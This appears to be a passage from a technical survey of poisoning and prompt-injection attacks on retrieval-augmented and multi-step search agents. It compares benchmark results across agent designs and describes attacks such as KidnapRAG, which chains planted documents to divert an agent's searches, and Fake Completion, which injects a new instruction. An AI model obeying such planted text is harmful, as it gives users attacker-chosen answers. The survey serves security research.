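The full attack succeeds 40% of the time. Replacing the hop 1 passage lowers the rate to 20%, and replacing the hop 2 passage instead lowers it to 30%, which credits hop 1 with 20 points and hop 2 with 10. These credits total 30 points, 10 fewer than the full attack's 40. Adding each passage alone to a clean corpus gives credits of 30 and 20 points, which total 50 and so exceed the full attack's rate.

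The sums are wrong because either passage alone can corrupt some of the same answers. If no attack requires both passages and neither passage interferes with the other, then out of every 100 answers, 20 can be corrupted only by the hop 1 passage, 10 only by the hop 2 passage, and 10 by either. Replacing one passage doesn't protect those last 10 answers, because the other passage can still corrupt them.

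The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves this by averaging over the orders in which the passages could be added. If v(S) is the ASR with planted passages only at the hops in S, the credit for hop i is:

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(earlier hops and i) − v(earlier hops)]

When hop 1 is added first, it contributes 30 points and hop 2 contributes 10. When hop 2 is added first, each hop contributes 20. The averages are 25 points for hop 1 and 15 for hop 2, which sum to 40. Averaging in effect splits the 10 overlapping questions equally between the two hops.

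Replacing one passage at a time gives too much credit when the passages work only together. If neither passage succeeded alone but both together succeeded 40% of the time, replacing either one would remove the whole effect. Each would then be credited with 40 points, for a total of 80. The Shapley value would instead give each hop 20 points.

Choi and colleagues' chained attack shows this kind of overcounting. It succeeded on 39% of HotpotQA questions against ReAct running Qwen2.5-32B. Leaving out the chain's opening documents cut that rate by 18 points, leaving out the middle ones cut it by 11, and leaving out the final ones cut it by 39. These drops add up to 68 points, which is more than the full attack's 39% success rate.

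A simpler convention is to attribute a failure to the earliest error. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive step of a failed run as the earliest critical error that caused the failure, and uses 184 failed runs with that step labelled. This suits a developer looking for the first thing to repair. But if the agent accepted a false claim at both hops, this method would attribute the failure to hop 1 and not show that the hop 2 passage could have caused it alone.

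Shapley credits take more computation. Three hops require eight combinations and five hops require 32, each with enough runs to give a stable rate, so Shah samples some of the possible orders rather than testing all of them. The differences in credit between hops can also be too small to trust. In the two-hop example, with 100 questions and one run per combination, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point gap between the hops is about 11 points, so those data could not firmly establish that hop 1 matters more.

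Shah validated the method on simulated processes with known causes, which are much simpler than real search agents. In one simulation, failure required two particular steps out of three to go wrong, and the method gave those steps nearly equal credit and the third almost none.

### Hidden reasoning, varying reruns and changed queries

Adoption is hard to measure because evaluators can score only what the agent writes. Bi and colleagues could not score it for GPT-5.6-sol, whose logs contained tool calls and final answers but no text in between. They left those entries blank because a zero would have implied that the model never recovered.

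Even among models that write between searches, the amount of visible adoption varies widely. With the standard prompt, the benchmark recorded it in 55 runs for Kimi-K3 and one for Claude Opus 4.8. Yet Claude endorsed invented brands in 30% to 52% of exposed runs, depending on the level of attack, and Kimi did so in 32% to 38%. The difference in recorded adoption probably has more to do with how much each model writes between searches than with how often the attack succeeds.

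Shah notes that reruns of a hosted model can differ even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding and because providers process requests in batches. Restarting a run at one step also makes the agent repeat every later decision, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because the decisive later step sometimes comes out differently. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step where a fresh decision still has a statistically clear effect on it.

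A useful control for measuring a planted passage's effect is to rerun from the same step with the passage left in place. Suppose reruns of a failed run fail 60% of the time with the planted passage and 20% of the time with a genuine passage in its place. The planted passage's effect is then 40 points. Comparing the 20% with the original run, which counts as a 100% failure rate, would give 80 points, but the other 40 are due to chance.

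Repeating runs does not remove the uncertainty from having few questions. Choi and colleagues ran each of their 12 settings three times, and in every setting their attack beat the best rival by more than the variation between runs. But when they resampled the 100 questions in each setting, the lead was statistically clear in only nine of the 12.

Changed queries are harder to handle because replacing a passage can lead the agent to another that it would not otherwise have read. Suppose the corpus contains both the Zamperla passage and the one that places Mack Rides in Italy, and the agent accepts Zamperla and answers "Italy". If the evaluator replaces the Zamperla passage, the agent correctly identifies Mack Rides, searches for it, reads the other planted passage and answers "Italy" again.

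Replacing either passage alone leaves the answer unchanged, so one-at-a-time replacement credits neither. The Shapley value credits each with half, although the model never read the Mack Rides passage in the original run. Forcing the agent to keep its original queries would prevent it from reading that passage in the rerun, but the agent would then search for Zamperla even after learning that Mack Rides built the coaster. We need the log of what the model read to establish which passage acted in the original run, and the reruns to determine whether removing that passage would have protected the user.

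## Passages written for one search, tested in systems that search repeatedly

Few experiments record runs in that much detail. Most plant passages designed for a single search in the sources that a more elaborate system searches, then report how often the system gives the attacker's answer. Two studies of this kind appear to disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that such passages worked about as well against several newer designs as against a single search. Choi and colleagues found that the *PoisonedRAG* attack hardly ever produced the attacker's response in agents that search repeatedly. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions they used and the goals they set for the attack.

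### Thirteen attacks on seven designs

RAG Security Bench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, runs 13 attacks against a single-pass system and six more elaborate designs. The single-pass system uses GPT-4o-mini and reads five passages. Each type of attack has its own 100 target questions from Natural Questions. The six designs fall into four groups:

- Sequential: AAR searches once and then answers, like the baseline, but uses a retriever trained to work with many language models.
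- Branching: SuRe searches once, drafts several candidate answers, summarises the evidence for each and returns the candidate that ranks highest.
- Conditional: Adaptive-RAG uses a classifier to decide whether a question needs a search. If it does, the system searches once.
- Loop: IRCoT searches again until its response contains an answer. FLARE has the model answer from memory and searches only if the model gave its own answer a low probability. RQ-RAG decides whether to search, then splits the question into sub-queries and clears up ambiguities.

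AAR, SuRe and Adaptive-RAG never search more than once, so only the loop designs bear directly on multi-step retrieval.

Seven of the attacks aim for a false answer the attacker chose. They include the black-box *PoisonedRAG* attack and a white-box version that uses access to the retriever to find wording that ranks well. AGGD finds such wording more efficiently. The prompt-injection attacks replace the persuasive text with a direct instruction to give the false answer. The two CorruptRAG attacks build passages around both the correct answer and the false one, so that each passage can succeed without the others.

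The other six attacks are meant to make the system reply "I don't know". The three Jam attacks do this for particular questions, and AgentPoison, BadRAG and Phantom do it for any question that contains a trigger phrase. The table gives the ASR of each attack, where success means the chosen false answer for the first seven and a refusal for the other six.

| Attack | Single-pass | AAR | SuRe | Adaptive-RAG | IRCoT | FLARE | RQ-RAG |
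|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG*, black-box | 62% | 66% | 48% | 55% | 60% | 11% | 70% |
| *PoisonedRAG*, white-box | 64% | 66% | 48% | 60% | 64% | 11% | 66% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% | 100% | 67% | 94% | 94% | 4% | 71% |
| Prompt injection, white-box | 97% | 100% | 67% | 97% | 97% | 4% | 58% |
| AGGD | 51% | 62% | 37% | 45% | 51% | 6% | 57% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 100% | 47% | 90% | 85% | 4% | 63% |
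| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 89% | 63% | 83% | 87% | 12% | 73% |
| JamInject | 85% | 87% | 47% | 85% | 85% | 2% | 2% |
| JamOracle | 87% | 97% | 21% | 87% | 87% | 5% | 11% |
| JamOpt | 59% | 65% | 4% | 64% | 62% | 3% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 99% | 51% | 26% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 6% |
| BadRAG | 35% | 18% | 7% | 34% | 34% | 3% | 4% |
| Phantom | 0% | 20% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

### Attacks that transfer

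IRCoT's results are within four points of the single-pass results for every attack, and within one point for most. At first sight, this is strong evidence that repeated search neither amplifies nor dilutes these attacks.

However, a single search can usually answer a question from Natural Questions. IRCoT stops once its response contains an answer, and a planted passage supplies one in the first round. IRCoT therefore probably searched only once in most runs, although Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of searches. If so, the result shows only that the option to search again gives little protection when the system doesn't use it.

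The benchmark includes HotpotQA's multi-hop questions only in its single-pass tests, where black-box *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 81% of them. The architecture tests use Natural Questions and two versions of it with enlarged corpora.

The results for RQ-RAG are more mixed. Black-box *PoisonedRAG* did eight points better against it than against a single search, which would count as amplification. The gap is eight questions out of 100, so it could be chance, though RQ-RAG was also more vulnerable on both enlarged corpora. One possible reason is that a short factual question leaves little to split up, so its sub-queries may stay close to the original wording and give the same passages several chances to rank.

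Attacks that rely on instructions or refusals did much worse against RQ-RAG. White-box prompt injection fell from 97% to 58%, and JamInject from 85% to 2%. An instruction tied to the user's exact question may be less effective when the model is working on a sub-query, and a refusal on one sub-query doesn't necessarily determine the whole answer. The results don't test either explanation. Because the same design change can help one attack and greatly weaken another, an average over all 13 would hide most of the differences between them.

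Not every gain comes from extra searches. SuRe searches only once, yet it cut black-box *PoisonedRAG* from 62% to 48%, while IRCoT cut it by only two points. Drafting and comparing several answers seems to have helped more than being able to search again. Results also depend on the retriever. With AAR, which uses a different retriever, CorruptRAG-AS rose from 89% to 100%, while AgentPoison, which tunes its trigger phrase to a particular retriever, fell from 99% to 51%.

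The passages in these tests could also have been more persuasive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the *PoisonedRAG* texts. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them instead, single-pass success rose from 62% to 84% with the same model reading them. They did not repeat the architecture tests with the stronger texts.

### Why FLARE resists nearly everything

FLARE is the main exception, with no attack succeeding on more than 12% of questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its adaptive retrieval, which skips the search when the model's confidence is already high, so the planted passages never reach the model.

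In the probability model, exposure falls and the other two probabilities may not change. This is quite different from the escape argument, because FLARE does well mostly by not searching.

Deciding whether to search isn't enough to protect a system, though. Adaptive-RAG makes the same kind of decision, but its rates stay within seven points of those for a single search, presumably because its classifier sent most of these questions to the retriever. The protection depends on how often a system skips the search, and a system that skips it often loses much of the benefit of retrieval.

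The Phantom tests give a rough idea of how the two systems compare without an attack, because the retriever returned almost none of Phantom's passages to the single-pass system. The single search answered 99% of those questions correctly and FLARE 71%. FLARE also gained less from good evidence. With thirty extra correct passages per question, and black-box *PoisonedRAG* passages still in the corpus, it answered 77% correctly, compared with 89% for the single search.

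An attacker can also choose which questions to target. The questions in Natural Questions mostly cover general knowledge that a model may have learned in training. FLARE's model should be less confident about last week's news, an obscure product or a company's internal policy, so the system would have to search. The model also has little knowledge of its own on these topics that could contradict a false claim.

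### Does rewriting the query protect the system?

In their conversation test, Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn each target question into a five-turn dialogue. The first four turns introduce the topic and include the assistant's replies. The last turn asks the target question in different words, with pronouns in place of the key names. The system rewrites that last turn as a standalone question, searches with it once, and gives the model the five retrieved passages and the whole conversation.

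With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, the success rate of black-box *PoisonedRAG* fell from 62% to 44%, and correct answers rose from 27% to 49%. The share of retrieved passages that were planted fell from 96% to 65%. This is consistent with the rewritten query matching the planted passages less closely.

But the same paper also has evidence that rewriting is not the whole explanation. In a separate test of defences, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each question before a single search, and this rewording alone made almost no difference to the attacks. Black-box *PoisonedRAG* still succeeded on 62% of questions, black-box prompt injection fell from 94% to 93%, and CorruptRAG-AS rose from 89% to 96%.

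The conversation must therefore have changed the wording much more than a paraphrase does, or changed something besides the wording, and it probably did both. A paraphrase usually keeps the names in a question, whereas the rewriter has to recover them from earlier turns. The model also receives four rounds of helpful dialogue written by a model that had access to the correct answer, and some of it may point towards that answer.

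Prompt injection results also suggest that an attack's success depends on more than retrieval. The black-box version fell from 94% to 17% in the conversation test, although planted passages still made up about half of what the model read. The injected instruction tells the model how to answer one particular question, and the user had reworded that question.

*Confundo* reported a large drop, so the effect of rewording evidently varies between attacks and setups. A sub-query differs from a paraphrase or a rewritten chat message because it is often about a different fact altogether. For example, "In what country is Mack Rides based?" is not a rewording of the question about Lost Gravity. Exposure could therefore fall much further in a real multi-hop search than in either of these tests.

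In the conversation test, the benchmark also counted refusals as successful attacks when planted text could hardly have caused them. For the three trigger attacks, the retriever returned almost none of the planted passages, yet the systems replied "I don't know" on 20% to 73% of questions, depending on the attack and the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was around 70% for all three attacks. Evaluating attacks that aim to cause refusals requires measuring how often the same system refuses without an attack.

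### The same attack in a ReAct agent

Zhang and colleagues also tested a ReAct agent on StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The agent consults a memory of 10,000 earlier questions with worked solutions, and the attacker adds false entries to it. Black-box *PoisonedRAG*, adapted to this setting, produced the attacker's answer on 25% of questions with GPT-4o, 40% with GPT-4o-mini and 67% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. CorruptRAG-AK did so on 51% to 94% of questions across seven models.

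These rates overstate the attacks' effectiveness for two reasons. The planted entries use the target question's own vector as their search key, which is a closer match than an attacker could normally get by writing ordinary text. And on a yes-or-no question, an agent that is merely confused will often give the attacker's answer by chance. The test also has no single-pass result on the same questions, so it can't show whether multi-step retrieval amplifies or dilutes planted passages. It does show that an agent built to reason in several steps can still accept a false answer often.

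### Twelve tests with an implausible target

Choi and colleagues compared their own attack with seven others, including *PoisonedRAG*. They tested two agent designs, ReAct and WebThinker. They ran ReAct with Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.3-70B and removed its command for looking up a string on a page. They ran WebThinker, which is designed for models trained to reason at length before answering, with QwQ-32B or a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained for WebThinker.

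The questions came from three multi-hop datasets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. The HotpotQA corpus holds 5.2 million documents, the MuSiQue corpus about 48,000, and the 2WikiMultihopQA corpus about 126,000. All systems used the same retriever.

Choi and colleagues planted five documents for each observed sub-query and opened each document with that sub-query, which made these passages more likely to be retrieved by the system's sub-queries than passages matched only to the user's question. A response counted as correct if it contained the right answer, and as a successful attack if it contained the attacker's answer. Each table cell gives correct answers without and with the *PoisonedRAG* attack, followed by the attack success rate (ASR).

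| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 44%; ASR 8% | 32% → 13%; ASR 10% | 60% → 37%; ASR 2% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 75% → 56%; ASR 8% | 38% → 20%; ASR 4% | 54% → 41%; ASR 0% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 71% → 64%; ASR 4% | 23% → 8%; ASR 5% | 57% → 34%; ASR 2% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1 | 68% → 57%; ASR 9% | 17% → 8%; ASR 7% | 58% → 35%; ASR 2% |

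On average, the agents gave the attacker's response in about 5% of runs (the attack success rate, or ASR), while their accuracy fell by 17 points. The accuracy loss was larger than the ASR in all twelve settings, so someone who looked only at the ASR would conclude that the agents had resisted the attack. WebThinker with QwQ-32B, for example, lost about two thirds of its correct answers on MuSiQue but gave the attacker's response only 5% of the time.

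Some of the smaller losses may be noise. *PoisonedRAG* lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on HotpotQA by seven points, but a different attack in the same setting appeared to raise it by five. Losses of 15 to 24 points, which occur in eight of the twelve settings, are much harder to dismiss as noise.

### How an agent can reject the claim and still fail

An agent might reject the attacker's response and still answer wrongly for several reasons, the simplest being that planted text crowds out genuine sources. WebThinker reads the top five results of each search, and the attacker has planted five documents for each expected sub-query, so planted text can fill the whole list. If the agent searches for the maker of Lost Gravity and every result is planted, it may reject all five and still not learn that Mack Rides built the coaster. It might then guess the Netherlands, where the ride stands.

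The planted text may also lead the agent to reject the correct answer without adopting the attacker's. Or the agent may use up its searches (WebThinker allows ten) looking for better evidence. The published rates don't separate these cases. A useful control would be to plant documents that rank just as high but make no claim about the answer. If accuracy fell by the same amount, crowding would explain the damage.

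One comparison suggests that planted passages work better when they closely match the sub-queries. Choi and colleagues repeated some WebThinker tests, assuming the attacker couldn't see the agent's reasoning or queries. On HotpotQA, QwQ-32B got 73% right under *PoisonedRAG*, about the same as without an attack, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 5 points instead of 11. On 2WikiMultihopQA, however, DeepSeek-R1 still lost 22 points, almost as many as in the original test. The HotpotQA figures fit the idea that unmatched passages seldom reach the model, but they are weak evidence because each test had only 100 questions.

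RQ-RAG shows a similar gap between attack success rate and accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The three Jam attacks made it refuse at most 11% of questions, but it answered only 48% to 59% correctly. Under JamInject, 39% of its answers were neither correct nor refusals. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, since RQ-RAG got only 77% right in the Phantom tests, which used different questions.

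### Is the low success rate really dilution?

Choi and colleagues illustrate the escape argument with a run in which ReAct had to say whether Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya are both orchids. A planted document from one of the rival attacks claimed that "yes" was wrong and that the correct response was a harmful phrase. The agent noted the conflicting information, returned to the original question and searched for the second plant.

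But a system that searched only once might also have rejected a harmful phrase, because it is such an implausible answer to a question about orchids. Finding out would require a single-pass test.

The paper's second target, a database command for listing users, is no more plausible as an answer than the first. *PoisonedRAG* produced it in 0% to 2% of runs, but accuracy still fell by an average of about 13 points.

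Other tests of ReAct suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on the target output. Zou and colleagues aimed for plausible false answers and succeeded on 52% to 72% of questions. Success rates were 25% to 67% in the StrategyQA test, which used yes-or-no answers, and 0% to 10% when the target was a harmful phrase. The comparison is loose because these experiments used different models and datasets, but all three tested an agent that could search repeatedly, so it is hard to attribute the drop to repeated search.

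The rival attacks provide a cleaner comparison. One, Fake Completion, makes the task look finished and then issues a new instruction. Against ReAct running Qwen2.5-32B, it produced the harmful phrase on 35%, 61% and 53% of questions in the three datasets, within five points of the multi-stage attack that Choi and colleagues designed for such agents. Against ReAct running Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 0%, 1% and 1%. Both agents used the same retriever and the same loop of thoughts and searches. That loop gave Qwen little protection, so most of Llama's resistance must come from the model or from how it handles the prompt.

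These results are good evidence that planted passages can badly damage an agent that searches repeatedly, even when the attacker doesn't control its answer, but much weaker evidence that repeated search prevents the attacker from controlling the answer.

### Designs and comparisons still missing

Few studies have tested poisoning attacks while varying only the number of searches. Bi and colleagues compare one search with many, but only for shopping questions. *Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of RAG systems under poisoning, goes too far in stating that no earlier work had evaluated such attacks against agentic, multi-agent or recursive architectures, since Zou and colleagues ran tests with ReAct and RAG Security Bench included loop designs.

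The large studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues both left out several well-known designs: self-ask; Self-RAG, which trains a model to criticise the passages it retrieves; Search-o1, which lets a reasoning model search while it reasons; and Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when and what to search. Results for ReAct may not carry over to these systems. For instance, a model trained to criticise passages might reject more planted claims.

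IRCoT also belongs on the list, at least for the multi-hop questions it was designed to answer. RAG Security Bench reports an 81% success rate for black-box *PoisonedRAG* against a single search on HotpotQA. Running IRCoT on the same 100 questions, with the same model and planted passages and a log of every search, would supply the repeated-search result needed for comparison.

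## Experiments on redundancy: how clean and planted copies compete

A system that searches more often also reads more genuine text. An attacker's five passages can fill one list of five results, but over four searches they may compete with fifteen genuine passages. This is the usual argument that repeated search dilutes planted text, and it covers two kinds of evidence that work quite differently.

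- Same-fact redundancy: several clean passages state the fact that the planted passage gets wrong. For Lost Gravity, the coaster's own article, the park's website and a news report might all name Mack Rides as the maker.
- Cross-hop redundancy: evidence found for one hop contradicts a false claim about another. Suppose the user asks when the German company that built Lost Gravity was founded. A system that has accepted Zamperla will search for its history and read that the company is Italian, which doesn't fit the question.

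The main experiments measure same-fact redundancy, mostly in systems that search once.

### Adding correct texts to the corpus

Zhang and colleagues enlarged the corpora of five question-answering datasets in two stages. The medium enlargement adds five texts supporting the correct answer to each target question, and the large one adds thirty. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts, and each opens with a copy of the target question, as *PoisonedRAG* passages do. The number of planted passages stays the same. The table shows the results for black-box *PoisonedRAG* against a single search, where success again means that the system gives the attacker's chosen false answer.

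| Dataset | ASR, original | ASR, 5 added | ASR, 30 added | Correct, original | Correct, 5 added | Correct, 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 27% | 65% | 89% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 13% | 64% | 88% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 6% | 34% | 68% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 20% | 49% | 84% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 8% | 52% | 89% |

ASR falls sharply on every dataset, but accuracy recovers more slowly. Without an attack, the system answers at least 97% of the questions correctly on every enlarged corpus. With five added texts, the attack still lowers accuracy by 33 points on Natural Questions and 63 on MS MARCO, where 36% of the answers are neither correct nor the attacker's. A moderate amount of clean evidence can therefore keep the system from giving the attacker's answer without leading it to the correct one.

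Correct texts added to the corpus displace some planted passages from the top five, which lowers exposure. They also give the model evidence against any planted passages that remain, which lowers adoption. On Natural Questions, the planted share of the retrieved texts falls from 96% to 48% with five added texts and to 19% with thirty.

Adoption must account for much of the first drop, because at 48% the model's input still contains two or three planted passages on an average question. Planted text still succeeded 41% of the time in Zou and colleagues' test with fifty retrieved texts, where its share was far smaller. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a filter for retrieved passages, reports 66% for an unfiltered system with five planted texts among fifty, also on Natural Questions. The models and setups differ, but the contrast suggests that the content of the other texts matters more than their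 number, since irrelevant passages lower the planted share without contradicting the planted text.

### Attacks that survive the competition

CorruptRAG-AK withstands added correct texts much better than *PoisonedRAG*. With five added on Natural Questions, it succeeds 50% of the time, although its passages make up a slightly smaller share of the retrieved texts (40%, against 48% for *PoisonedRAG*). Zhang and colleagues credit its design, in which each passage can succeed alone. The passages also mention the correct answer, so they can give the model a reason to reject the clean texts. With thirty correct texts added, the attack still succeeds on 20% of the questions in Natural Questions and 44% in MS MARCO.

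In tests of the related CorruptRAG-AS attack, the protection depends heavily on the retriever. With Contriever, the benchmark's default retriever, the attack's passages fall to 7% of the retrieved texts after the medium enlargement, and the attack succeeds on about 15% of questions. With another version, Contriever-MS, they make up 54% and the attack succeeds on 66%. Both tests use the same corpus and the same number of correct texts.

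The five added texts also probably ranked higher than five ordinary sources would have, because a genuine web page or encyclopedia article rarely opens with the user's question, as these do. And the attacker doesn't plant more texts in response.

The HotpotQA result is less relevant to multi-step retrieval than it looks, because the added texts support the correct answer to the whole question. For Lost Gravity, the equivalent would be a passage that repeats the user's question and explains that the answer is Germany. A system that finds this passage does not need to identify Mack Rides first, so the two-hop question in effect becomes a one-hop question. To test redundancy at an intermediate step, an experimenter would have to add clean texts about who built the coaster, keep its country of manufacture in a separate source, and run both kinds of system on the enlarged collection.

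### Retrieving more texts in one search

A single search can also bring in more evidence by returning more texts. On the original Natural Questions corpus, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks stayed highly effective however many texts the retriever returned. Even without an attack, most questions had only one correct text in the top five, and retrieving more added mainly irrelevant ones. Irrelevant text may slightly protect some models, as in Zou and colleagues' test, but not reliably.

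In the enlarged corpora, longer lists included more of the planted passages, but the attacks generally did not become more successful because the extra correct texts offset the extra exposure. The exceptions were the two CorruptRAG attacks, which did better with longer lists after the medium enlargement. When correct texts fill most of a short list, a longer list lets in planted passages that ranked just below the cutoff.

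Extra searches could likewise bring in either more correct texts or planted passages that the first search missed.

### What additional planted copies do

The attacker can add copies too. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests one, three and five planted passages per target in a system that answers questions about building rules. A single planted passage always appeared among the sources the answer cited, so further copies could hardly increase exposure, but they still helped the attacker. Going from one passage to five raised the rate at which the attacker's value replaced the true one from 16% to 22% in one set of questions and from 11% to 27% in another. The share of answers missing the true value rose from 40% and 34%, respectively, to about 60% in both sets.

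The benefit of adding planted texts may level off quickly. In *TRIS*'s unfiltered system, two planted texts among fifty succeeded on 47% of questions and five succeeded on 66%, but with six to twenty, the rate stayed between 48% and 56%. The tests with six or more used only 25 questions, too few to distinguish a plateau from a modest rise or fall. A single planted text never succeeded in this system, which is odd because single texts have worked well elsewhere.

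If two or three planted passages do most of the damage where little clean text opposes them, an attacker with a fixed number of passages can spread them over several hops. This makes it less likely that having few planted passages at each hop would be enough to protect a multi-step system.

### Clean and poisoned databases

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, varied clean and planted copies separately. They took 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO and ran a single-pass system in 432 configurations, covering every combination of:

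- two datasets, three retrievers and two language models;
- two, three or five retrieved texts;
- one poisoned database, one poisoned and one clean, or two poisoned;
- four ways of cutting documents into chunks.

The second database was a copy of the first, so adding it without poison doubled the clean text but added no planted text. Each planted passage opened with a sentence containing the question and the false answer. A regression estimated the average effect of each setting. Exposure means that a planted passage appeared among the retrieved texts, and ASR means that the planted passage led the model to give a manipulated answer.

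| Change | Exposure | ASR | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 3 texts instead of 2 | +4.2 points | Not among the five largest effects | Not among the five largest effects |
| Retrieve 5 texts instead of 2 | +9.2 points | Not among the five largest effects | Not among the five largest effects |
| Add a clean second database | Not among the five largest effects | −4.4 points | +6.0 points |
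| Poison the second database as well | Not among the five largest effects | +6.2 points | −6.6 points |

Combining the last two rows gives the effect of going from one poisoned database to two, which doubles both the clean and the planted text. This raises ASR by an estimated 1.8 points and lowers correct answers by 0.6. Both changes are close to zero, as we'd expect if the balance between clean and planted copies matters more than the total. But the published coefficients have no margins of error, so these small changes could easily be noise.

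Retrieving five texts instead of two raised exposure by 9.2 points. Its average effect on ASR was not among the five largest, so it was below 4.4 points. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that more exposure does not necessarily mean more success. But the effect on ASR varied considerably. Deeper retrieval often raised ASR with weaker retrievers, and the interaction between dataset, retriever and depth was one of the strongest in the study.

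Redundancy also mattered less than some ordinary design choices. Switching the language model from Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b raised ASR by 16.9 points, and replacing keyword search with graph-based retrieval lowered it by 14.3 points. The clean database helped far less than Zhang and colleagues' added texts did, probably because it only duplicated existing documents and so gave the model no new evidence. It did push planted passages down the ranking by an average of 1.7 places.

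When a system searches the same corpus several times, every search can reach the planted passages as well as the genuine ones. This is closer to the case with two poisoned databases than to the case with a clean one. To get the benefit that Pereira and colleagues measured for a clean source, the system would have to search somewhere the attacker has not reached.

### What a second search adds

A second search adds redundant passages about a disputed fact only if it covers that fact again. For example, a system's first search for the maker of Lost Gravity might return three planted passages naming Zamperla, one clean passage naming Mack Rides and one irrelevant text. The table shows invented results for two possible second searches, each returning five new texts.

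| Searches made | Texts naming Zamperla as maker | Texts naming Mack Rides as maker | Other texts | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search only | 3 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Then "Which company designed and built Lost Gravity?" | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| Then "In what country is Zamperla based?" | 3 | 1 | 6 | 30% |

The planted share falls furthest in the last row, but the system is no better protected than before, because texts naming Zamperla as the maker still outnumber those naming Mack Rides by three to one. The new texts are true and probably agree that Zamperla is Italian, which makes the wrong answer look well supported. An evaluator who tracked only the planted share would wrongly conclude that the second search had diluted the attack.

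Most multi-hop systems search again to find the next fact, so they behave more like the last row. For example, if IRCoT searches with the sentence "Zamperla manufactured Lost Gravity", it may retrieve the planted passages again along with pages about Zamperla.

With five correct texts added to the Natural Questions corpus, black-box *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 12% of questions against IRCoT and 24% against RQ-RAG, compared with 11% against a single search. As on the original corpus, these questions seldom need a second search, so the comparison gives only weak direct evidence about repeated search.

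### When the correct fact has one source

Even a system that returns to the disputed fact may find few passages that support the truth. An encyclopedia normally has one article per subject, and the name of a coaster's manufacturer may appear only in the coaster's article and the manufacturer's. A final answer such as "Mack Rides is German" is likely to have many sources, because people write about companies more than about individual rides. An attacker who targets the bridge entity can therefore face less competition from clean passages than one who targets the final answer.

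*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) also raises the risk of crowding out. Crowding out does more harm when only one text contains the truth, because losing that text leaves nothing to contradict the planted claim. If there are six correct texts, losing one still leaves five.

Even when a second source exists, the system may need to know the right answer already to find it. The article on Mack Rides might list Lost Gravity among the company's coasters, but a system that has accepted Zamperla as the manufacturer has no reason to open that article. The open web may have more sources on the ride, but an attacker can also publish several pages that appear to corroborate one another.

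Cross-hop redundancy could help in these cases because it doesn't depend on finding another source for the same fact. But it only works if a later hop contradicts the planted claim, and often the later passage just doesn't mention it. Zamperla's article doesn't mention Lost Gravity, but a model could reasonably ignore that because the article wouldn't list every ride the company has built. Nothing in the original question, "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?", conflicts with the answer "Italy" either.

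The version of the question that mentions "the German company" contains a check, but an attacker who knows the question can plan for it. Instead of Zamperla, the planted passage could name Gerstlauer, another German ride maker. The next search would show that Gerstlauer is German, and the system would report the wrong founding date.

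## Passages written to work across several steps

Extra steps mostly hinder passages written for one search, but other attacks exploit the way a system turns what it has just read into its next query. The attacker plants a passage to try to influence what the system searches for next. These attacks provide the best evidence for amplification, although the two main studies don't include a single-pass test of the same attack.

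### Diverting the search

Choi and colleagues designed their attack, KidnapRAG, for agents that search repeatedly. It uses three kinds of planted document:

- Opening documents rank well for the agent's own sub-queries and give it a reason to search for something unrelated to the question.
- Middle documents turn up in the diverted searches, and each one sends the agent on to another search in the same direction.
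- Final documents supply the attacker's response.

The diverted searches are about a subject the attacker invented, so the corpus contains no genuine text on it. The attacker also plants five versions of each middle document, enough to fill a list of five results. More searching usually brings in more genuine text, but only if the searches stay on topic.

KidnapRAG gets the agent to abandon the question, whereas in the Zamperla attack the agent accepts a false fact but keeps looking for the country that made Lost Gravity. KidnapRAG's final documents also contain an instruction to give a particular response rather than a false claim, which makes the attack closer to prompt injection than to *PoisonedRAG*. A chain of documents might work better or worse for planting a plausible false fact.

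The table shows KidnapRAG's ASR when the target is the harmful phrase, followed by the highest ASR among the seven rival attacks in the same setting.

| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39%; rival 35% | 66%; rival 61% | 54%; rival 53% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64%; rival 16% | 78%; rival 21% | 62%; rival 18% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51%; rival 4% | 57%; rival 18% | 46%; rival 8% |
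| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1 | 23%; rival 9% | 53%; rival 7% | 39%; rival 10% |

On average, KidnapRAG succeeded on 53% of questions, compared with about 5% for *PoisonedRAG*. It also cut correct answers from 52% to 18%, twice the drop that *PoisonedRAG* caused. KidnapRAG's lead was statistically clear except in the three settings with Qwen, where the strongest competing attack was Fake Completion. When the target was a database command, another competing attack did slightly better than KidnapRAG with Qwen on HotpotQA, at 42% against 39%.

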